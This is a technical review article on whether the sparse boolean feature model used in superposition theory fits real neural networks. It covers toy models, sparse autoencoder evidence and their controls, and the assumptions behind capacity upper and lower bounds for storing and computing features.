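# How realistic is the sparse boolean feature model behind superposition theory?

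## The model and what it assumes

In superposition, a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has neurons. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain what trained networks compute by breaking them into parts that people can understand. This is hard because many neurons, especially in large language models, respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is a leading explanation for why they do. Theorists have proved how wide a layer must be to hold, or compute with, a given number of features. Most of these proofs assume the sparse boolean feature model, in which each feature is either on or off and only a few are on at any one time. This simplification makes the mathematics tractable, but how well trained networks fit the model is an open question.

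### Activations, features, directions and readouts

A neural network passes its input, such as a passage of text, through a series of layers. Each layer has m neurons, where m is the layer's width, and produces a list of m numbers called activations, one per neuron. This list, written a, is a vector, or a point in m-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French", and f_i is its value on a given input. It is hard to say exactly what counts as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of the features "cat" and "car". The second, any property that people understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein folding may learn a chemical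 structure that no chemist has described yet. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. As a result, nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model to check a theory against.

The model links features to activations through directions. Each feature i has a fixed vector w_i in the m-dimensional space, and the activations are the sum of these vectors, each scaled by the value of its feature:

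a = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_n w_n = Σ f_i w_i

Here n is the number of features, and k is the number with a non-zero value on a given input. The model requires only that each feature's value, once computed, enters the activations linearly, as a multiple of one vector. Computing the value can be complicated, as it is for a feature such as whether a text is in French, which depends on the text's letters in a complicated way. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to define the linear representation hypothesis, but with "approximately equal" in place of the equals sign.

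A readout is a rule that recovers f_i from a. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights v_i. Putting the formula for a into that sum gives

v_i · a = (v_i · w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i · w_j) f_j

The term containing f_i is the signal. The other terms are interference, which is error from other active features whose directions overlap with the readout. If all the directions were at right angles, setting v_i = w_i would remove the interference. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, so some must overlap once n exceeds m. The interference can still be manageable for two reasons. First, the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with m. Second, a feature whose value is zero adds nothing to the sum, so there are few sources of interference when few features are active.

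Superposition depends on overlap between directions, and a neuron that responds to several features does not prove that their directions overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features stored along the axes of two neurons. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Prieto and colleagues therefore define superposition by two conditions. The directions must overlap, and some readout must still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. They measure accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the readout's mean squared error to the variance of f_i. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the readout does no better than always guessing the average.

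### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one neuron, and Shi and colleagues work it out in closed form. Let f_1 and f_2 be on/off features, each on with probability p, independently of the other. Store them in opposite directions, w_1 = +1 and w_2 = −1, so that the single activation is a = f_1 − f_2. To read them back, use the ReLU, a function common inside neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The readout for f_1 is ReLU(a) and the readout for f_2 is ReLU(−a). There are only four possible inputs:

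| f_1 | f_2 | a | Readout of f_1 | Readout of f_2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1−p)² |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | p(1−p) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | p(1−p) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p² |

The readout is exact in the top three rows and wrong in the last, where the two features cancel and the neuron looks just as it does when both are off. No cleverer readout could fix this, because the activation is the same number in both cases. The mean squared error on each feature is therefore p². The variance of an on/off feature is p(1−p), which gives

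R² = 1 − p² / (p(1−p)) = 1 − p/(1−p)

At p = 0.1 this is 0.89, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.99. As the features become rarer, one neuron gets arbitrarily close to representing two of them.

A linear readout does much worse. The best prediction of f_1 from a weighted sum and a constant is p + a/2. Subtracting this prediction from f_1 leaves an error of (f_1 + f_2)/2 − p, whose variance is p(1−p)/2, half the variance of f_1. R² is therefore 1/2 at every p, even when the features are very rare. A linear rule applies the same weight to positive and negative activations, so the −1 that f_2 produces affects the prediction of f_1. If a linear readout scores poorly on a real network, the feature may still be present and readable by a slightly different rule.

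The alternative to sharing is to use the neuron only for f_1 and drop f_2. If the network always outputs 0 for f_2, its total error is p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. A fairer comparison has the network output f_2's average value instead. That lowers the error to p(1−p), and sharing is then better only when p is below 1/3.

Three features can share two neurons with their directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, so that each pair overlaps by −1/2. If one feature is on, the ReLU removes the −1/2 from the other two readouts and recovery is exact. If all three are on, the directions cancel and the activations are zero. If two are on, each of them reads 1/2 when it should read 1. A threshold at 1/4 corrects this if features can only be on or off. If they can take any strength, a readout of 1/2 might come from a feature at half strength or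 from one at full strength with a neighbour on, so even this small example depends partly on the assumption of on/off values.

### The toy model of 2022

Much of the theory goes back to a small network that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data. They had no access to the true features of any real network, so they made some up. Each input was a list of n feature values. Each value was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the list into m neurons by the formula above and then tried to rebuild it:

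f'_i = ReLU(w_i · a + b_i)

Here f'_i is the rebuilt value and b_i is a constant, the bias, that the network learns along with the directions. The readout of each feature uses that feature's own direction. Training minimised a weighted squared error,

L = Σ I_i (f_i − f'_i)²

summed over features and inputs, where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i costs. Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons for this design. Many features of the natural world are rare (most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King), there are far more useful features than neurons, and some features help with a task more than others.

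With five features of unequal importance and two neurons, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs like the pair in the example above. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had neurons. The team also trained networks with two features and one neuron, varying the importance of the extra feature from a tenth to ten times that of the other. Depending on importance and sparsity, the network ignored the extra feature, gave it the neuron to itself, or stored the two as opposites. The solution changed abruptly from one to another.

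Their explanation rests on inputs with a single active feature. On such an input, feature i adds error to the readout of feature j only if w_i · w_j + b_j is positive, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Negative overlap therefore adds no error, and a slightly negative bias prevents error from small positive overlaps as well. This argument covers most of the loss when inputs with two or more active features are rare, which requires n(1−S), the average number active at once, to be well below one. Nobody expects a large language model to meet that condition, and later versions of the toy model drop it. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same architecture with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average.

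The toy model and the sparse boolean model differ in the values their features can take. In the toy model, active features take a range of values, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their choice of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 was arbitrary. The boolean version appeared when researchers tried to prove theorems about computation. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) write the activations as the same sum of directions but restrict each f_i to 0 or 1, with at most k of them equal to 1 on any input. On/off values make it natural to ask whether a network can compute logical functions of its features, such as "A and B", while everything is still in superposition. Hänni and colleagues list the restriction to boolean features among the limitations of their results.

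### Six premises

The model consists of six separate claims about features. Few papers use all six in their strictest form, and a network could satisfy some but not others.

1. Features are on/off: f_i is 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues assume this. The toy models do not, since Elhage and colleagues draw active values from the range 0 to 1 and Guo and colleagues from 0 to 2.

2. Each feature has one direction. A single number f_i describes the state of the feature, and the vector w_i is the same on every input. A feature that needed two numbers, such as a position on a circle, would break this premise.

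3. Few features are active at once. In the strict form, no input has more than k active features, with k much smaller than both n and m. In the looser form, each feature is active with a small probability p, so that np are active on average. These are not equivalent. With 10,000 independent features and an average of 50 active, the count on a given input typically strays from 50 by about 7, so a cap set at 50 would fail on a large share of inputs.

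4. Features are alike in frequency and importance. All have the same p, and an error on one costs as much as an error on any other. Elhage and colleagues call the case in which features are also independent "uniform superposition", and they studied it because it is easier to reason about. They expected superposition in real networks to be non-uniform.

5. There is no structure in which features occur together. When inputs are random, this means that features switch on independently. When a theorem covers every sparse input, it means that any combination of up to k features counts as possible, including combinations that no real text would produce. According to Prieto and colleagues, most work on superposition has used features that are sparse and uncorrelated.

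6. The inputs belong to a stated class. A worst-case guarantee bounds the readout's error on every input with at most k active features, whereas a random-input guarantee bounds it with high probability for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The example with one neuron shows the gap. Its ReLU readout is perfect on every input with k = 1 and fails in the worst case at k = 2, but on random inputs it is right with probability 1 − p².

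The type of readout matters as much as any of these assumptions, though it is a choice about the decoder, not a claim about features. Hänni and colleagues compare two standards. Theirs requires a linear readout to come within a small error ε of the true value on every input. The one they attribute to the toy model allows a ReLU after the weighted sum and requires only that the error be small on average. If two features that share a neuron with opposite signs are rare enough, they meet the second standard but not the first.

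### How researchers estimate the features of real models

Testing these premises on a trained network requires some way of finding its features. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard form. An encoder turns the activations a into a long list of numbers z_j, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as a sum of learned directions d_j, each scaled by its z_j, plus a constant. The units of this list are the latents, and there are usually 16 to 64 times as many of them as there are neurons. Training minimises

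‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

where â is the rebuilt version of a. The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and the constant λ sets how heavily. Some variants drop the penalty and directly fix how many latents may be active. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do so. SAEs have produced millions of latents from large language models, many with an obvious meaning.

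This evidence is limited because SAEs have several of the premises built in. The decoder can only add up single directions, so an SAE returns one-dimensional units whether or not the network has any. It would split a feature that filled a circle into several latents, each covering part of the circle. Training also penalizes activity, which makes an SAE less likely to represent a feature that is on most of the time as one latent. The experimenter largely chooses the number of active latents, so that number is weak evidence of how many features the network itself has active. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs on the same layer with targets ranging from 80 to 320. Finding sparse, one-dimensional latents with an SAE is therefore weak support for premises 2 and 3. SAE evidence against those premises deserves more weight, because it appears despite the design. SAEs are more neutral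 on premise 1, since a latent can take any positive value.

SAEs can also miss features when the data is built to be additive and sparse. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, independently of each other. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, one type of SAE, TopK, found 99.9 percent of them. The three other types found almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. One of these, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. With unequal frequencies, which are more realistic, TopK found 43 percent of the features and the other three found between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Counting features with an SAE is therefore likely to undercount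 rare ones.

Real activations have no known directions to compare with an SAE's, so Korznikov and colleagues used deliberately restricted SAEs as controls. They trained these and ordinary SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. To score interpretability, they had one language model write a short description of a latent from the texts that activated it, and another use that description to guess which of 100 new texts would activate it. Half of the texts did, so random guessing would score 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, and SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored about 0.87.

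The directions in that control could move as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting point stayed at or above 0.8, an angle of up to 37 degrees. Describing this as a result about random directions, as people sometimes do, therefore overstates it. The limit left plenty of room to learn something, although Korznikov and colleagues regard it as very little. A unit vector with cosine 0.8 to a random direction can still have cosine 0.6 to a learned one, whereas two unrelated directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The version with fully frozen directions was clearly worse at reconstruction, explaining about 57 percent of the variance against 85. It did nearly as well on another common test, which measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as the sentiment of a text, scoring 0.69 against 0.72. Shi and colleagues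 point out that the rest of the SAE kept learning in all the controls. The experiment undermines the inference from a high interpretability score to a correctly identified feature.

Another control supports the same conclusion. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights scored about as well as SAEs for trained models, even though trained models contain far more to find. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that some latents do not reappear when researchers repeat the SAE training from another random start. The latents that do reappear are easier to interpret. A perfect score on new texts was about 4.5 times as common among them as among the unstable latents, whose descriptions tended to concern spelling, capital letters and punctuation. A latent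 is best treated as an estimate of a feature, and a reproducible latent as a somewhat better estimate.

Trained SAEs still beat the controls by a wide margin in some of the tests in the survey by Shi and colleagues, mostly those with a known right answer. One test used a network trained on transcripts of chess games, where the true state of the board is known. SAEs trained on this network scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from their latents, while SAEs trained on a random network of the same design scored 0.01. Linear readouts trained directly on labelled board positions reached 0.98, so even here the SAEs missed some of what the network represented.

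## Where the assumptions enter the capacity proofs

Few capacity proofs use every premise of the sparse boolean model, and a false premise undermines only the proofs that use it. The effect also depends on the kind of bound. An upper bound on width is proved by constructing directions and weights for which that width is enough, and it fails if real features are harder to handle than the construction allows. A lower bound shows that no network below some width can do a whole task, and it no longer applies if real networks only have to do an easier part of that task.

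### Storing features

Storage requires many directions with little overlap, and random choice supplies them. Pick n unit vectors in m dimensions at random. For any two of them, the chance that their overlap exceeds μ in size is at most 2·exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is below n²·exp(−mμ²/2). Whenever that number is at most 1, some set of n vectors has no overlap above μ. Solving for n gives

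n ≤ exp(mμ²/4)

At a fixed tolerance μ, the number of directions therefore grows exponentially with the width. The argument so far is geometric and assumes nothing about features except that each has one fixed direction.

Sparsity enters with the readout. Suppose that at most k features are active, that no value exceeds 1 in size, and that the network reads each feature along its own direction. Each active feature then adds at most μ to the interference, for a total of at most kμ. To keep the error within ε, set μ = ε/k, and a sufficient width is

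m = 4 (k/ε)² ln n

The factor k² makes the required number of neurons grow quickly with k. For a million features and ε = 1/4, the formula gives about 3,500 neurons at k = 2, about 88,000 at k = 10 and 8.8 million at k = 100. In the last case, giving every feature its own neuron would take fewer neurons. The argument works for any feature values between −1 and 1, not just on/off values. It also doesn't require the features to be independent, because the bound kμ holds whichever k features are active.

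A better linear readout would not reduce the required width much. Shi and colleagues report a lower bound that is also nearly quadratic in k, for a fixed error below 1/2 and k at most of order log n. Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations can work with a width of order k log(n/k). The lower bound applies to a single linear readout that must be accurate for every combination of k features and every choice of their signs. A network whose features occur in only a few combinations might therefore need less width than the bound implies, though the construction would still work for it unchanged.

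### Computing every AND in one layer

To study how a network computes new values rather than just storing existing ones, Hänni and colleagues chose a task they call Universal AND, in which one layer must make the AND of every pair of n features available to a linear readout. ANDs are a natural test case because any logical function of a few on/off features is a weighted sum of the features and their ANDs, plus a constant. For example, "x or y" equals x + y minus the AND of x and y. This already relies on the on/off assumption, because the identity fails for other values.

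A single neuron can compute one AND with the formula

ReLU(x + y − 1)

A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the AND of two boolean features. The sum inside the ReLU is −1 when both features are off, 0 when one is on and 1 when both are on, so the output is 1 only when both are on. With other values the formula no longer gives an AND, since two features at half strength produce 0 and one feature at strength 2 produces 1 on its own. Using a separate neuron for every pair of n features would take about n²/2 neurons, or 5 × 10¹¹ for a million features.

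The construction saves neurons by sharing them. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features, with each feature included with probability p. The weights are 1 and the bias is −1, so the neuron outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if there are none. The readout for the AND of two features is the average output of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

A small example shows why this works. With 10,000 neurons and p = 1/20, each feature belongs to about 500 subsets. Two given features share about 25 of these, and three given features share 1.25 on average. The readout for features A and B is the average over their 25 shared neurons:

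| Active features | Outputs of the 25 neurons | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| A | All 0 | 0 |
| A and B | All 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 2 if the subset also contains C, otherwise 1 | About 1.05 |
| A and C | 1 if the subset also contains C, otherwise 0 | About 0.05 |
| C and D | 1 if the subset also contains C and D, otherwise 0 | About 0.0025 |

Interference stays low when k is small, because each additional active feature can add about p to the error. If A and 19 other features were active but B was not, the readout would be about 0.95 instead of the correct value, 0.

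The number of features matters because a million features form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples, and some of these will by chance share many more neurons than average. To control the worst cases, Hänni and colleagues set p to log²n/√m, which gives each pair about log⁴n shared neurons. For any fixed k, they reach error ε with a width of order log⁸n/ε². The width is therefore polylogarithmic in n (it grows only as a power of log n), even though the number of ANDs grows as n².

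The proof does not assume that features are independent. The randomness is in the network's weights, and the inputs can be anything with at most k active features. For any one input, the chance that the random weights produce too large an error shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. There are only about nᵏ such inputs, so for fixed k the chance of failing on any of them also goes to zero. Some single choice of weights therefore works for all of them, including inputs that an adversary picks. Correlations between features cannot break the result unless they push the number of active features above k. This step also needs k to be small, since nᵏ would grow too fast if k could grow freely with n.

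The guarantee doesn't depend on features being equally frequent or equally important either. The construction computes every AND to the same accuracy, however common or useful it is. If features are unequal, though, the network may use neurons to compute ANDs that it could ignore.

The result is also highly asymptotic. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂(n)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for n = 10⁶ features. Dividing by ε² with ε = 1/4 raises this to 4 × 10¹¹, almost one neuron per pair of features. Even if we ignore ε and set the unstated constant to 1, the width is smaller than the number of features only when n exceeds about 1.3 × 10¹³. The theorem omits constant factors, so it doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, and natural logarithms would reduce the first figure to 1.3 × 10⁹.

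Hänni and colleagues explain that their proof uses much weaker probability bounds than the best available because they care only about growth rates. The eighth power is therefore not evidence that sharing neurons in this way requires billions of them. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee at the size of a real layer, such as the 2,304-dimensional Gemma layer described earlier.

Hänni and colleagues prove a similar result for a layer with normally distributed random weights and no bias, so the ANDs can be readable without carefully chosen weights. The readout for a pair adds the activations of the neurons to which both features contribute with the same sign and subtracts the others. Finding an AND with a linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned it or uses it. The capacity in these theorems is the number of functions available to later layers, which may be much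 larger than the number a trained network uses.

### Inputs in superposition and deeper networks

In the example, each feature had its own input. In a deep network, the features usually arrive in superposition, and the layer has to read them from overlapping directions before it can combine them. Hänni and colleagues give a width of order √n/ε² for this case, up to powers of log n. Each neuron's weights are now a sum of the directions of the features in its subset, so the construction fails if a feature's direction changes between inputs. A corollary in the same paper allows n to be any fixed power of m, for inputs with exactly k active features.

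The paper's abstract, however, gives a width of n^(2/3) for the same one-layer task. In the body, that exponent comes from the requirements of networks with many layers, so the abstract probably quotes a width that leaves the features clean enough for further computation. Small readout errors would grow from layer to layer if left uncorrected, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with correction layers, which round slightly wrong values back to whole numbers.

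The two-thirds power follows from the condition under which rounding works. In a correction layer, each feature connects to each neuron with probability 1/√(km), so a neuron receives about n/√(km) features. Nearly all of them are off, but each contributes an error of up to ε. The connections have random signs, so the errors partly cancel and add up to about ε·√(n/√(km)). Rounding removes this total if it is below 1/3. The incoming ε is of order 1/√m, so at fixed k, and up to constants and logarithms, the condition is

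(1/√m) · √(n/√m) < 1

which simplifies to n < m^(3/2), or m > n^(2/3).

The paper's Theorem 8 uses correction layers to handle deep logical circuits. Each circuit holds n on/off values at each step and computes each new value from at most two old ones. If the circuit has L steps, where L is at most polynomial in n, a network with 2L layers can imitate it at a width of order n^(2/3)k², again up to powers of log n. The theorem guarantees this for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit stays sparse.

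The sparsity assumption is stronger here than in the one-layer result, because it allows at most k values to be on at every step of the circuit. Computation can easily increase the number of active features. For example, ten active features have 45 true pairwise ANDs. The factor k² also quickly cancels the savings in width. At n = 10⁶, n^(2/3) is 10,000, and k = 10 multiplies this by 100, so the width is already one neuron per feature even with all logarithms ignored. In general, the theorem gives superposition only when k is below about n^(1/6). The evidence for the theorem is also weaker, since Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

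### A lower bound from counting

Storing features takes few bits because the activations only have to encode one input at a time. If 10 of a million features are on, about 178 bits are enough to identify them. The weights have to encode a whole function from inputs to outputs, which takes far more bits. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) used this difference to prove the first lower bounds for computing in superposition.

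Their main task is an ordered list of n' ANDs, each of two features chosen from the n inputs. A single architecture must be able to compute every such list, with only its parameters changing from one list to another. Two lists that define different functions need different parameters, so N functions need at least N parameter settings. Almost all of the functions then need a description of at least log₂N bits. Merely reordering the same n' ANDs gives n'! different functions, and therefore

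bits ≥ log₂(n'!) ≈ n' log₂n' − 1.44n'

For a million ANDs this is about 18.5 million bits. Converting bits into neurons requires two more assumptions, that a network of width m has a constant number of layers with m × m weights each and that each weight has a constant number of bits. The total number of bits in the weights is then proportional to m², so the width must be at least of order √(n' log n'). With two layers and 8 bits per weight, a million ANDs need at least 1,075 neurons. A network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m features, although it can store exponentially many.

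This argument makes almost no assumptions about how the network represents features. It holds for any activation function, with or without superposition. It uses only inputs with two active features, and allowing more active features makes the task harder. A network that must handle features of every strength must also handle strengths 0 and 1. The lower bound therefore still holds if features are continuous, dense or multidimensional, as long as the network has to get the sparse on/off cases right.

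The vulnerable assumption is that the architecture must be able to compute any list of ANDs. Using log₂N as the number of bits amounts to treating all the functions as equally likely. If some lists were much more likely than others, those lists could have shorter descriptions, and the average number of bits would depend on the entropy of the distribution, which measures its unpredictability and can be far below log₂N. Adler and Shavit point out that their theorem gives no bound for any particular function, and a trained language model computes one particular function.

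They answer that the bound applies to the architecture before training, when it could still learn many different functions. They sketch how this might extend to language models by considering the same architecture trained on a text of r words in different shuffled orders. If sufficiently different orders always led to clearly different models, the architecture would need at least about r log r bits. They do not attempt a proof. Even if the conjecture is right, a language model doesn't need to be able to learn every shuffled text, because real text is a very unusual arrangement of words.

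Equal importance enters through the choice of test inputs. The bound allows errors on a fixed fraction of these inputs. If they covered every possible pair of active features, a network that always output zeros would be right on nearly all of them, because with a million ANDs and a million features, only one pair in 500,000 has an AND to compute. Adler and Shavit instead use n' test inputs, one for each AND, with only that AND's two features active. This gives every AND the same weight. If a few ANDs mattered much more than the rest, a network could drop the unimportant ones and use fewer parameters than the bound requires.

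The proof also depends on the order of the outputs. Its n'! functions all compute the same set of ANDs and differ only in which output carries which AND. Inside a real network this order may be irrelevant, because the next layer can adapt to any order. Adler and Shavit therefore also count unordered sets of ANDs. For a million ANDs of a million features, the requirement without errors hardly changes and is still at least 18.9 million bits, because there are so many pairs of features to choose from. But when errors are allowed, their bound for unordered sets falls to O(n') bits.

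Counting sets also explains why Universal AND can use so few neurons without contradicting the lower bound. Only one set contains all the pairs, so the unordered count gives zero bits for a network that computes them all. The information about which pair is which is in the readouts, which Hänni and colleagues do not count as part of the layer. Shi and colleagues also attribute the difference between the results to the tasks, and not to an approximate readout, since any error below 1/2 disappears when a threshold at 1/2 turns the readout into 0 or 1.

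### A construction close to the lower bound

Adler and Shavit also built a network for the ordered task. Its width is of order √n' log n', which is within a factor of √(log n') of their lower bound. The network has a constant number of layers, keeps both inputs and outputs in superposition, and gives exact answers after thresholding.

Hänni and colleagues assign a random set of neurons to each input feature. Adler and Shavit instead assign a random set to each AND and connect both of its inputs to that set. An input that feeds many ANDs therefore connects to many neurons, so it is more likely to share some with another input by chance. At this width, two inputs that each feed n'^(1/4) ANDs share about log n' neurons by chance, which is roughly the most the method can handle. Inputs that feed more ANDs need other methods, and those that feed more than √n' ANDs also need a detector that switches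 off a block of outputs when two of these inputs are active together.

If a third feature were active, the detector would also suppress a correct AND between that feature and one of the busy inputs, so this version of the construction requires k ≤ 2. For larger k, Adler and Shavit run many copies of the network on different random selections of the inputs, which multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log n. With a million inputs, a million ANDs and all unstated constants set to 1, the width is about 20,000 at k = 2 but 9.5 million at k = 3. Using one neuron per AND would take only a million neurons. The two bounds are therefore shown to match only for extremely sparse inputs.

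### Limitations and the premises behind each result

Both papers openly state the assumptions behind their constructions. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to on/off features and also consider it an open question "whether a significant fraction of features are sparse in practice". They suggest that networks may partly use combinations of dense features, and that an accurate linear readout may be the wrong standard for some features. They add that their whole view of computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

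Adler and Shavit concede that their approach "does not fully capture the continuous nature of modern models" and that the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of active features. They also warn that their lower bounds "may overstate the constraints for unordered, permutation-invariant tasks". They do not list weighting every output equally as a limitation, although it may matter more for real networks, where some computations are far more useful than others.

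In the table below, "not used" means the result still holds when the premise is false. The storage column covers both the random directions and the lower bound for linear readouts.

| Premise | Storage | Universal AND, one layer | Deep circuits | Ordered ANDs, construction | Ordered ANDs, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off values | Not used | Used | Used | Used | Not used |
| One direction per feature | Used | Used | Used | Used | Not used |
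| Few features active at once | Used | Used | Used at every step | Used, with k ≤ 2 | Not used |
| Equal frequency and importance | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used | Used |
| Any combination can occur | Used only by the lower bound | Not used | Not used, apart from rare exceptions | Not used | Used, since every listed pair must occur |
| Inputs covered | All with at most k active | All with at most k active | Nearly all that stay sparse | All with at most 2 active | A fixed share of the test inputs |

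## Guarantees for every sparse input and for typical inputs

The storage formula in the previous section makes the width grow with k² because the readout has to be accurate on every combination of k features, including combinations that never occur. If the readout only has to be accurate on typical inputs, a width proportional to k is enough, up to logarithmic factors. For a million features with 50 active, this reduces the sufficient width by a factor of about 70.

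### Three kinds of guarantee

Under a worst-case guarantee, the estimates of all n features are within ε of their true values for every sparse input. Under a random-input guarantee, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a random input. An average-error guarantee bounds only the squared error averaged over inputs, and usually over features as well.

If no input has more than k active features, a worst-case guarantee implies the other two. The reverse implications are much weaker. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.005. An estimate that is wrong by 1/2 or more has a squared error of at least 1/4, so at most 0.005/0.25, or 2 percent, of the estimates can be that wrong. With a million features, that still allows an average of 20,000 wrong estimates per input. To show that all million are right at once, a proof has to establish how quickly large errors become unlikely, which can't be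 determined from the mean squared error alone.

A readout can also have a small average error and recover nothing. If 50 of a million on/off features are active at a time, a readout that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.00005, but its R² is about 0. A random-input guarantee rules out this readout because it requires all n estimates to be right at once, and the all-zero readout fails on every input with an active feature.

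### Where k² and k come from

If the feature directions are n random unit vectors in m dimensions, the overlap between two of them has a typical size of 1/√m. This is because the squared overlaps of any unit vector with m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so by symmetry its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/m.

When k features are on, the interference in the readout of another feature is the sum of k such overlaps. If they all have the same sign, the sum is about k/√m. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel. Their variances add up to k/m, so the typical sum is √(k/m). Keeping the interference below ε then requires

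k/√m < ε, or m > k²/ε², if the overlaps align

√(k/m) < ε, or m > k/ε², if their signs are random

The logarithms come from the largest errors and overlaps. On a random input, all n readouts have to be accurate, and the largest of n normally distributed errors is roughly √(2 ln n) times the typical one. This raises the second width to about 2k ln n/ε². In the worst case, the active features are the k whose directions overlap most with the readout. Their overlaps are each about √(2 ln(n/k)) times the typical size, which raises the first width to about 2k² ln(n/k)/ε².

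### An example with a million features

If a layer with m = 10,000 neurons stores n = 1,000,000 on/off features along random directions, the overlaps between directions have a typical size of 0.01. With k = 50 features active at a time, the typical interference is √(50/10,000), or about 0.07.

The largest interference over all million readouts is usually about 0.35, five times the typical value. The rule √(2 ln n) gives a slightly higher figure, 0.37. The 50 active features should read 1, and the lowest of their readouts is usually about 0.85. A threshold at 1/2 therefore comfortably separates active from inactive features. According to the normal approximation, the chance that any feature falls on the wrong side is below one in a million for each random input.

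The same threshold can fail when only a few badly chosen features are on. For a typical feature, the 12 directions that overlap with it most have an average overlap of about 0.044. If those 12 features are on and everything else is off, the readout is 12 × 0.044, or about 0.53, which exceeds the threshold even though the feature is off. With the 50 most overlapping features on, the readout is about 2.1, twice what it should be for a feature that is on.

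Almost every feature has such a set of 12, but 12 features picked at random have a chance below 10⁻³⁸ of pushing any of the million readouts past the threshold. Both can be true because there are about 2 × 10⁶³ ways to choose 12 features from a million.

A third way to assess the same layer is by its average error. Before thresholding, the mean squared error of a readout is k/m = 0.005, which is 100 times the variance of a feature, so R² is about −99. Better weights would not help much, because Shi and colleagues' lower bound on the average error of any linear readout implies that the average R² of independent, equally frequent features cannot exceed m/n, which is 1 percent in this layer. In the earlier example with two features and one neuron, the limit is 1/2, which is the value found there. Thresholding still makes this layer's readouts almost perfect, but only because the features are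 known to be on/off.

### A lower bound for linear readouts

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proved that no arrangement of directions, random or not, avoids the nearly quadratic requirement. The paper distinguishes the claim that a network represents its features linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. Earlier work often treated the two as one claim.

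Their theorem concerns the smallest width at which some choice of directions and readout weights keeps every error below ε, for all feature values between −1 and 1 with at most k of them non-zero. A width of order

k² log n / ε²

is enough, by the argument from small overlaps given in the previous section. For fixed ε, the width must also be at least of order

(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

The two bounds differ mainly by a factor of log k. At fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width.

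The proof of the lower bound uses an n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is v_i · w_j, the response of readout i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. Because the readouts and directions all have m dimensions, the table's rank (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most m. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if m is too small, some feature must interfere with another by more than ε/k.

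One such pair does not contradict the guarantee, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of n/(4k+1) features. Each group must contain an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are enough such pairs for at least one readout to respond too strongly to 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign. Turning on those k features together produces an error above k · ε/k = ε, which contradicts the guarantee.

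This lower bound requires ε > √5 · k^(3/2)/√n. Some such condition is unavoidable, because n neurons are always enough and k² eventually exceeds n. Garg and colleagues consider the condition unimportant because they are mainly interested in k of order log n, but it matters in the example above. With a million features and ε = 1/2, it holds only up to k = 36.

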